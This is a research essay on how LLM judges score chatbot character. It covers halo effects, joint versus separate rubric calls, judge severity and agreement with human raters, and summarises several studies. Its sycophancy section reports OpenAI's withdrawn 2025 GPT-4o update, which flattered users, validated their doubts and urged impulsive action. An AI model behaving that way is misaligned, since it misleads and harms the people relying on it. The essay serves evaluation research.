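A more direct test is to edit a reply so that only one quality changes. If a developer deletes a remark that every setback is a chance to grow, the score for lecturing should improve and the score for honesty should stay the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports a related test of seven judges, using small edits that changed either the meaning of a text or only its register. The judges scored 0.945 for staying steady when only the register changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. They generally detected when a claim became broader but largely missed when it became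 more certain. A judge with this weakness could give an overconfident chatbot the same honesty score as a careful one.

### Five criteria and an overall verdict

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users. In a single call, each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. This is especially suspicious for completeness and conciseness, since covering more usually takes more words.

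Feuer and colleagues then used a regression to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores:

| Judge | Variance in the overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 90% |

Adding interactions between the criteria, like the one between warmth and candour in the business-plan example, explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more. This is some evidence against interactions in these verdicts, but the criteria are so closely correlated that an interaction would be hard to detect.

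The two main results seem to conflict. If one general impression determined all five criterion scores, it should also have determined the overall verdict, and the regression should have explained nearly all the variation in verdicts. Both results could hold if the correlations mainly reflect how the models rank over many questions, where random error averages out, while the regression deals with individual verdicts. Consistent with this, the criteria explained almost all the variation once the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which summarise each model's wins and losses in one number. If so, some of the 0.93 correlation may be real, because a better model may give answers that are better in most respects.

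Feuer and colleagues treat the unexplained variance as a failure to follow the rubric. Someone who favours overall judgement might call it a gestalt signal. Without a second judge's residuals, nobody can tell whether it is either of these or noise. Part of the variance may also come from judges weighting the criteria differently for each question. The prompt told them to consider how much each criterion should matter for the subject of the question, so the weights could properly change, and a regression with fixed weights counts any such change as unexplained.

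All of these judges are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the regression with current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a 2026 judge would do. A developer who already collects both kinds of score could run the same analysis without collecting any new data.

### Do LLM judges show more halo than people?

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 2,377 school essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, with five scores each, and the rest were in English. To avoid counting true correlation as halo, Sunkavalli used residuals:

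1. A statistical model predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion.
2. Subtracting the prediction from the actual score gives a residual.
3. The average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria is the measure of halo.

A judge adds to halo here by scoring one essay higher than the model predicts on every criterion. Five high scores for a good essay don't count as halo, because the model predicts them. Scoring above the prediction doesn't prove the judge made an error, since that judge could be right about the essay and the others wrong.

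Sunkavalli had planned to compare the judges' halo on the Portuguese essays with that of trained human raters on two sets of English ones. The judges came out worse, by just over the margin fixed in advance. Sunkavalli then had the LLM judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed:

| Essays compared | LLM judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
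| Portuguese for judges, English for people | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| First English set for both | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set for both | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' estimated halo rose sharply in the second analysis, although their scores hadn't changed. This is probably because that analysis put them in the same statistical model as 11 LLM judges, so the estimate of each essay's quality depended mostly on the LLMs' scores. A person who disagreed with the LLMs about a whole essay would then seem prone to halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Halo figures from studies with different raters or rubrics can't be compared, so a figure from essay scoring can't show how much halo a character judge has.

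In a simpler and more useful comparison from the same study, six of the cheaper judges scored 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with a separate call for each of the five criteria. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli hadn't planned this test in advance, but it compares the same judges on the same essays. It doesn't show that the separate scores were more accurate, because a judge that scored every item at random would have no halo.

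### One call for all the items, or one call each

Scoring items together can also change verdicts in ways that halo doesn't explain. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference, meaning that the verdict on one item depends on which other items are in the prompt. The paper tests for it on HealthBench, a set of medical chatbot conversations, each with its own checklist. Qwen3-32B gave every item the same verdict in joint and separate calls in only 36% of conversations.

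That figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because one changed verdict is enough to spoil a match. The two methods agreed on 88.7% of individual items. If changes were independent, a conversation with nine items would match completely about a third of the time ($0.887^9=0.34$). Random variation between runs doesn't fully explain the changes, since the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an evaluation with a different random seed. On a set of scientific answers scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's joint and separate scores grew from 0.20 with two items to 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the items or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts.

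The halo effect makes scores more alike, but interference between items scored in the same call can also make them differ more. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it scored them separately. When it scored them together, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support. A character judge that scores warmth and honesty together might likewise report a difference that isn't in the reply, which could mislead a developer.

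The proposed remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains a judge to reason about each item in a joint call as it would if it saw that item alone. The target comes from a slowly updated copy of the same judge, so the method needs no human labels. For Qwen3-32B, the share of complete matches rose from 25% to 42% on the scientific answers and from 41% to 59% on general instructions, but stayed at 36% on HealthBench. Developers can use SARA only on judges whose weights they can train, which excludes most of the strongest models.

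SARA also assumes that separate verdicts are better than joint ones. The researchers acknowledge that this may be wrong, because related items can provide useful context. On HealthBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1, the reference judge, on 77% of items when it scored them jointly and 73% when it scored them separately. For Qwen3-32B, agreement was 82% with joint scoring and 83% with separate scoring.

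Rao and Callison-Burch had three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each score nine sets of essays, answers and dialogues with both methods, and compared the results with human labels. Accuracy differed significantly in only 4 of the 27 comparisons, two in favor of each method. Luna and Gemini were about 6 percentage points more accurate on learners' essays when they read the whole rubric at once. With separate calls, Luna was 5.3 points more accurate on answers to general questions, and Gemini was 4.5 points more accurate on HelpSteer2's assistant replies. Only the two essay results remained clearly significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

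Switching methods still changed 12% to 24% of individual verdicts, depending on the judge, while repeating the same joint calls on a smaller sample changed 7% to 14%. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so model updates, rather than the method, may explain some of the difference. The changes were about as likely to move verdicts away from the human labels as towards them.

This result is much better for joint scoring than Huynh and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o did far worse on yes-or-no questions when it answered them all in one call. The newer judges reason before they answer, which may help them distinguish the items, but the tasks and prompts also differed.

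### What shared errors cost

In the earlier example of ten items with a reliability of 0.4 each, an error correlation of 0.30 lowered the total's reliability from 0.87 to 0.64. For $k$ items with reliability $r$ and errors that correlate at $\rho$, the total's reliability is

$$\frac{kr}{kr+(1-r)\,(1+(k-1)\rho)}$$

Sunkavalli's figures of 0.31 for joint scoring and 0.16 for separate calls suggest trying 0.30 and 0.15 in this formula, again with items of reliability 0.4. A correlation between residuals is only a rough guide to a correlation between errors, so the results are approximate:

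| Error correlation | 4 items | 10 items | 20 items | No limit on items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Halving the error correlation improves the reliability of a rubric's total more than adding items does. Ten items scored separately give a more reliable total (0.74) than any number of similar items scored in one call (0.69 at most), and four scored separately do as well as ten scored together. Instead of lengthening a rubric, a developer might do better to shorten it and score each item in a separate call, provided the shorter rubric still covers the traits that matter.

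Rao and Callison-Burch's results don't contradict this, because they measured the accuracy of single verdicts. Two methods with the same error rate on each item can still produce totals that differ in accuracy, depending on whether the errors cancel out. Huynh and colleagues compared totals and found that GPT-4o's totals agreed better with experts' overall scores when it handled each question in a separate call.

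The price of ten calls depends on the length of the text. Rao and Callison-Burch's separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because most of the cost came from the reasoning and explanations that a judge writes for every item either way. On whole dialogues, which had ten items each, separate calls cost about 2.5 times as much with Gemini and 2.1 times as much with DeepSeek. These texts were short, though, and for long test sessions ten calls could approach ten times the cost of a single call.

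The developer could spend the same money on more conversations. Suppose separate calls cost twice as much. Scoring two conversations with one joint call each, and averaging the totals, gives a reliability of

$$\frac{2\times0.64}{1+0.64}=0.78$$

if the model behaves the same way in both and the errors in one are independent of those in the other. This is better than 0.74 from one conversation with separate calls. At ten times the cost, ten conversations would give 0.95.

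So for a single total, extra conversations are probably more worthwhile than separate calls. Separate calls are more useful when the developer wants to know which trait changed. Averaging over conversations won't remove an error that recurs in every one, such as a judge's tendency to score long replies higher, but separate calls might keep that error out of the honesty score.

### Errors that remain with separate calls

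An item's wording can affect its score even when the judge scores that item alone. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict an LLM judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on HealthBench items from each item's text, without the conversation or the reply. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails) was 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

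This isn't necessarily a fault, because some items are harder to satisfy than others. HealthBench also includes items that describe bad behaviour and count as met only if the reply shows it, so words such as "fails" may predict a negative verdict because most replies don't misbehave. Bagaria and colleagues therefore had another model write one reply that satisfied an item and one that violated it. The judge assessed both replies correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44%, and got them the wrong way round in 18%. When the researchers kept the reply and reversed the meaning of the item, the verdict changed in only 17% of cases for one model's replies and 32% for another's.

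The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model, and another small model wrote the test replies, so current judges would probably do much better. But developers can easily repeat the test with character items. They can also vary the wording, as in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). Each time a judge rated a reply in that study, the researchers randomly chose a normal or reversed version of the scale for each trait, then converted the reversed scores back. A tendency to give high ratings whatever the wording would then largely cancel out over many replies.

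Severity is a much larger problem for anyone who uses a fixed threshold. On the Portuguese essays, which use a 1,000-point scale, Sunkavalli's most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. This 219-point spread doesn't show up in the correlations with human scores, which were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges. On the English essays, the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

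With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, failed 56% of all essays in the sample even though their human scores were passing. Adding a constant to the judge's scores, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%. Even after such a correction, a developer who uses a fixed threshold should expect mistakes near it.

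Judges' severity also changed when they gave the same Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones. Depending on the judge, the change ranged from −0.79 (roughly 140 points out of 1,000) to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Part of the gap between the form-letter reply's overall score of 5 and the 7.75 from its items could therefore come from the change of format. Before interpreting such a gap, a developer should subtract the average gap across many replies.

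A new version of a judge can also be harsher or more lenient than the old one, as happened in all five version changes that Sunkavalli tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a developer upgraded its judge between tests of two chatbot versions, the second chatbot could seem colder even though only the judge had changed. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions of the judge was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

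Running the same judge again doesn't help with any of this. Nine of the 12 judges were repeatable enough that a single run gave a reliability of at least 0.80, and the other three needed two runs. Even after averaging three runs, the best judge's error was at least as large as the typical difference between two trained human raters on three of four sets of English essays.

Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in the Portuguese scores shows why. Leaving aside overall severity and a small effect of the essay topic, the judges' disagreements about particular essays had a variance of 3,471 and the variation between runs of the same judge had a variance of 1,877, so a single score has an error variance of 5,348. Averaging three runs of one judge divides only the second part by three, leaving 4,097. Averaging one run from each of three judges takes the same number of calls but divides both parts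 by three, leaving 1,783. The real benefit of three judges is smaller, because this calculation counts any error that all the judges share as a real difference between essays.

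## What each method has caught and missed in model character

Using several judges reduces error in the scores a developer collects, but it doesn't reveal a fault that none of those scores measure. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days.

### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before release. Automated evaluations covered ability, usefulness and personality. Safety evaluations tested mainly for direct harm by malicious users. Experts on the staff spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

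OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the favourable figures more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the model, which then flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

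This is a good real example of an overall impression picking up something the evaluations had missed. But no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The testers may have sensed the sycophancy without being able to name it, as Polanyi would expect, or they may have disliked something else. OpenAI concluded that they had noticed something important, but by then it knew what had happened.

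The case also doesn't show that a sycophancy item would have missed the problem, because OpenAI didn't have one in its release checks. OpenAI has since begun adding sycophancy evaluations, but it doesn't report in its account running them on the withdrawn version, which would have been the obvious test.

Overall judgements also contributed to the mistake. A thumbs-up and a preference between two replies are both overall verdicts. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, and it believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' quick verdicts therefore probably helped cause the fault. Users' verdicts in the trial also failed to reveal it, and the only warning came from experts who had spent a long time with the model. Who gives an overall judgement, and how long they have used the model, may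 matter more than whether the judgement is overall.

The weight such a warning deserves depends on how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, which OpenAI doesn't report. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so 23% of flags would be right. At that rate, a flag would justify investigating before deciding whether to cancel the release. The best response would be to read transcripts until someone can name the problem, then write an item for it and score both versions.

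### A large fall that an average nearly hid

A single scoring item revealed the problem in a later OpenAI model. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 49 models on emotional support. Each model had three-turn conversations with another model that played a user dealing with something like grief or loneliness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on nine items and had to support every score with a quotation. One item, advice restraint, measures whether a model holds back from giving advice when the user wants to be heard.

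From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17), while the mean of the nine items fell by only 0.32. Advice restraint accounts for about 85% of the net loss of 2.88 points across all items. Two other items rose by a combined 0.79, and the remaining six fell by about 0.2 each on average. A developer who saw only the mean would have noticed a slight decline without knowing which item caused most of it. In the study's wider comparison of leading models, GPT-5's mean was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's.

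This is strong evidence for reporting items separately instead of only averaging them. It is weak evidence about holistic scoring, because a mean of items isn't a holistic judgement. A holistic judge that saw GPT-5 give a grieving user a list of tips might have marked the conversation down heavily, or might have given it credit for the tips. The study also had an advantage that OpenAI's release team lacked in April 2025, because Huang and colleagues had thought of the fault and written an item for it before scoring anything.

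The nine items overlapped considerably. The two most closely related had a correlation of 0.90, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 71% of the variation in scores. Even so, one item fell sharply while the others hardly moved. A developer who had shortened the rubric, reasonably concluding that it measured little more than general quality, might have missed that fall. Correlations across existing models reflect how those models have usually differed, so they may not predict how a new version will differ. An item that looks redundant may therefore be worth keeping if a fall in that trait would do harm.

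The size of the fall is less certain than the interval suggests, because it comes from one judge, Claude. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to reflect and validate instead of advising unless the user asked for advice. Claude's rating of GPT-5's advice restraint rose by 3.46 points, but ratings of the same conversations by GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rose by only 1.67 and 1.50. The researchers note that Claude had scored GPT-5's normal behaviour unusually low, so it may also have exaggerated the original fall. A simpler measure also shows a decline in restraint, with GPT-5 offering unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1. When GPT-5.4 was later evaluated, its score was 1.71 points higher than GPT-5's.

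A low score on a named item suggested a fix, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment with peer reviews, and here the fix took only one sentence.

### Agreement between judges and agreement with people

Huang and colleagues also rewrote the rubric in terms of things a judge can count. This reduced the spread of scores among strong judges by 85%, and they agreed exactly in 19 of 20 cases. It hardly helped Qwen2.5-7B, a small, weak judge. For character, a countable item might be the number of suggestions a reply makes before the user asks for any. Judges could agree on that number, but "have you eaten today?" would count the same as a five-step plan for coping with grief. Better agreement between judges doesn't show that their scores have moved closer to people's opinions, and in Han and Kim's experiment with rewritten criteria, the scores did not move closer.

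Agreement with people was much weaker. The researchers applied the rubric to 74 real conversations in which one person had supported another. The judges came from four model families, and their scores had pairwise correlations of 0.62 to 0.85. On the 64 conversations with usable ratings from the participants, the judges' combined scores had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with those ratings. Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties, was only 0.15, whereas a rank correlation of 0.40 would usually go with a tau of about 0.27. The researchers attribute the weak agreement to the participants' 1-to-5 ratings, which bunched near the top, leaving few differences to rank.

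They also argue that 0.40 is close to the best anyone could expect, because people's ratings correlate with one another at only about 0.45. This sets the limit too low. By the square-root rule for reliability, a judge that perfectly captured the opinion people share could reach a correlation of $\sqrt{0.45}=0.67$ with one person's ratings, if people's errors are independent. So the judges may have had much room to improve. Huang and colleagues propose relying on checks that need no human ratings, such as whether different judges reproduce the same rankings. Those checks can reveal an unstable rubric, but judges that all misjudge good support in the same way would pass them.

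Juan Manuel Contreras compared judges with people on one trait at a time in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The 25 models each answered 20 prompts five times. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlations below are between the average ratings that each model received from judges and from people. The last column is a rough estimate of what the correlation would be without random error in the human averages, obtained by dividing by the square root of their reliability:

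| Trait | Judge–human correlation | Reliability of human averages | Estimate without human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (caution, refusing unclear requests) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user, engaging) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Boldness (originality, confidence, opinions) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
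| Deference (withholding judgement, staying in scope) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The average correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings was a mediocre 0.51, though much of the shortfall could come from the human ratings, since a typical model had only 37 of them. The evidence is weaker for deference, where the correlation's 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.59, so the judges may not have tracked people's opinions of it at all. A developer who validated a judge on guardedness could therefore be badly wrong to trust its deference scores.

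The corrected figures are only rough, because 25 models are few and the reliabilities are themselves uncertain. But they matter for another of Contreras's findings. The judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, against 0.44 for people's ratings, and he treats this as an example of judges' known bias towards reacting to length. Noise in the human ratings lowers their correlation with word count too. Correcting for it gives

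$$\frac{0.44}{\sqrt{0.31}}=0.79$$

which is not far below 0.87. The judges may rely on length only a little more than people do, at least for a trait on which length ought to count. It would be more worrying if length affected traits that have little to do with it. For responsiveness, the judges' ratings of individual replies had correlations of at most 0.16 with length, formatting and exclamation marks.

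For responsiveness, the judges' ratings correlated 0.53 with how the models described themselves in a questionnaire, while people's ratings correlated only 0.18 with it. Language models may have learned similar ideas of what a good assistant is, and may apply them both when describing themselves and when judging others. Contreras calls the evidence suggestive, because the study had too few models to rule out a simpler explanation. If these shared ideas are the reason, adding more LLM judges wouldn't expose the error.

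Judging speech may bring further difficulties. In *AEQ-Bench* (2026), models that can process sound judged the empathy of spoken replies. They matched people on coarse judgements of quality but were unreliable on fine details of vocal expression. Narrower questions are easier only if the judge can perceive what it is asked to score.

### Whether a character stays in character

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* comes closest to directly comparing overall and separate scoring of character. It tests whether a judge can tell when a line of dialogue fits a given personality. In the hardest of its three tests, the wrong answers are plausible, such as a line written for an extravert when the profile describes someone agreeable.

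The overall judge reads the profile, the dialogue and the line, and gives a score from 1 to 5. PRISM scores three aspects of the line: what the speaker is trying to do, how they relate to the other person, and their style. For each aspect, the prompt describes a manner that would fit the profile, one that would be unclear and one that wouldn't fit. For an agreeable character's way of relating to people, these might be warm, flat and blunt. PRISM then averages the probabilities that the model gives to the three fitting descriptions.

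These are the results on the hardest test. The first column counts a tie as half right, while the second counts it as a failure:

| Judge and method | Pairs in the right order | Right answer strictly first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, overall score | 58.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, overall score | 71.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 80.9% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4, overall score | 78.9% | 44.6% |
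| People, overall score (50 groups of answers) | 90.5% | 75.0% |

PRISM clearly helped the two small models, but ties exaggerate the benefit. A judge limited to five whole numbers often gives two lines the same score, whereas two averaged probabilities are almost never equal. On the easiest test, where each right answer has a single wrong alternative, Llama's overall scores put 70.9% of pairs in the right order if ties count as half right, but only 55.2% if ties count as wrong. This means that about 31% of pairs were ties. When Llama scored the two answers differently, it ranked them correctly 80% of the time, compared with 93% for PRISM. Leaving out the ties therefore reduces PRISM's gain from 38 points to 13, although it also favors the overall scores, since the ties are probably the harder cases.

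Splitting the question also seems to account for only part of the gain. On the hardest test, Qwen ranked the right answer strictly first 61% to 62% of the time when PRISM asked about just one aspect, whichever it was. That covers most of the rise from 36.5% to 68.2%. The improvement could come from using probabilities, or from describing what would and wouldn't fit each profile. To find out, someone would have to ask one overall question in the same format, with three descriptions and a probability for each.

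People also did best while giving a single score from 1 to 5. An overall score can therefore detect a near miss if the rater is good enough, and GPT-5.4's overall scores came close to Qwen's PRISM scores when ties counted as half. The study didn't test PRISM on GPT-5.4 because it needs access to a model's probabilities. It did test an instruction to consider the three aspects before giving the single score. With that instruction, GPT-5.4's strict result rose from 44.6% to 46.6%, while Qwen's fell from 36.5% to 28.4%.

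Other role-play research shows how a single agreement figure can hide large differences between judging tasks. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, checked their judge, Atla Selene Mini, against 250 ratings by one of the researchers. The overall kappa was 0.65, which most people would accept. Broken down by task, with 50 ratings each, the results were as follows:

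| What the judge decided | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply refuses the request | 98% | 0.96 |
| Which reply better answers a question about the character | 72% | 0.44 |
| Which reply better answers a general request | 58% | 0.12 |
| How well a line fits the character, from 1 to 5 | 64% | Not given |
| How strongly a reply shows a personality trait, from 1 to 5 | 62% | Not given |

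The narrowest question had by far the best agreement, as supporters of separate items would expect. But the researchers attribute the kappa of 0.12 for general requests to the judge having to choose a winner even when both replies were equally good or bad. For the two tasks closest to character, they report that the judge came within one point of the human rating 94% and 88% of the time. These rates are less impressive than they seem, because two raters choosing at random among 3, 4 and 5 would be within one point of each other 78% of the time.

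### How testers and developers score character

Independent testers and developers often collect several kinds of score, but they don't usually set out to compare them. EQ-Bench 3, a 2025 benchmark of emotional intelligence by Samuel Paech, has a judge compare two models' transcripts on eight dimensions, including empathy, depth of insight and an overall verdict, "overall EQ". The results determine each model's Elo rating. The leaderboard also shows scores for traits such as warmth and moralising, but these don't affect the ranking, which is sensible because more warmth isn't always better.

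EQ-Bench can score each transcript on its own against a rubric or compare transcripts from different models. According to its documentation, comparisons separate models much better, especially near the top, but cost about $10 to $20 per model instead of $1.50. A judge that consistently preferred one company's style would also separate models well, so better separation doesn't prove better judgement. Both methods use several criteria, so the difference is better evidence about comparing versus rating than about overall versus separate scores. The comparisons also cut transcripts short to limit length bias, which could hide that a model talks too much.

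A high score on this benchmark may not reflect how a model usually behaves as an assistant. EQ-Bench's *EQBench3 Report* on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, includes a scene in which a colleague may have blamed the speaker for thefts from the lunchroom. The prompt tells the model to play an emotionally intelligent human who is "essentially, yourself", and a model could do that well but still be condescending as an assistant.

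*Open Character Training* (2025) compares traits within a model instead of comparing models. It gives each trait an Elo rating based on how strongly the model prefers to express it, then measures how training changes the ratings. Training spread the ratings much further apart, and different starting models developed similar preferences. This gives a useful profile of what training changed, but Elo ratings are relative. A higher rating for warmth shows only that the model now favours warmth more over the other traits, not that it is warm enough or that people like the result.

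Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lets readers see whether the audit scores and the employees' impressions broadly agree. But the impressions are largely qualitative, so nobody can use the residual test to calculate what they add to the scores.

*AttuneBench* (2026) has more suitable data. It contains 200 real multi-turn conversations between people and models, and records how the person's mood changed, which behaviours occurred, which behaviours the person would have preferred, and which of two replies was better. A developer could use these records to test whether the preferred behaviours explain the overall choices. If people often chose the reply that did worse on the behaviours they said they wanted, the list of behaviours would be incomplete.

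The participants' opinions also matter because, as Pareto.ai points out in *Introducing AttuneBench*, only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what response they wanted. Most human ratings of character come from outsiders. The people in Contreras's study, for example, rated replies to prompts someone else wrote, so they could say whether a reply seemed cautious or wordy, but not whether it had helped them.

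### What single replies can show

A judge that sees only one reply at a time can still help detect a change over a long conversation if the developer collects replies at different points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did this with seven models playing eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. They wrote dialogues of more than 100 rounds, cut each one at ten points, and asked the same test questions after each cut. The judge also scored individual lines of the dialogues.

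The models gradually lost their assigned characters and went back to their usual style. This happened faster when the user asked for everyday help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when the user interviewed the character. Larger models stayed in character better but still drifted. The dialogues fit comfortably within the amount of text each model could handle, so the drift wasn't simply due to the instructions being cut off. A test that used only first replies would have missed the drift, whether it gave one overall score or a separate score for each trait.

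The characters came from prompts, so the result doesn't show that a model's default character fades too. If anything, the models kept their default character as the prompted one faded. The user's messages were also fixed in advance. A real user who receives flattery may ask for more of it, and a model that tends to agree may then go further. Detecting this drift requires users who respond to what the model says, whether they are real people or other models.

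Some faults consist of doing something too often. Unsolicited advice can be welcome in one conversation, so a single example says little about a model that gives it twice as often as its predecessor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

$$n=\frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

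separate conversations for each model. If the old model gives unsolicited advice in 20% of conversations and the new one in 40%, that comes to about 80. If the new rate is 25%, it comes to about 1,100. These numbers assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

Measuring a general trait with human ratings can require similar numbers. Contreras used 37 ratings per model. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.8 would have required about 90 per model for guardedness and about 330 for verbosity or deference. Those ratings should cover more than 20 prompts, because additional ratings of the same few situations can't show how a model behaves in others.

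Averages can also hide inconsistency. One model might score 4 for warmth in every conversation, while another with the same mean scores 5 in most and 1 when the user is angry. The second would be much harder to trust. A developer can find this inconsistency by comparing scores across types of conversation and reading the conversations that scored lowest.

Repetition is harder to find because each reply may be fine by itself. Suppose a model ends most conversations by telling the user that every setback is a chance to grow. A judge that reads the conversations one at a time may rate the line as kind each time, so the average score will be high, but a person who uses the model every day will soon find the line insincere. Scoring single replies better cannot reveal this, because the fault is their similarity.

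The developer could instead give a judge twenty replies from different conversations and ask what it would be like to receive them all. The developer could also count repeated phrases. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a tool called Spotlight, which finds groups of words that distinguish one set of texts from another without a list prepared in advance. Spotlight picked out "Magnificent" when Gemini 2.5 Flash played the boastful hunter Gaston, and "As an AI" when the same model was not playing a character. By the end of the long dialogues, the number of distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41%. A tool like this could compare two versions of a chatbot and find a new verbal habit before anyone had written an item for it, though people would still have to judge whether the habit was annoying.
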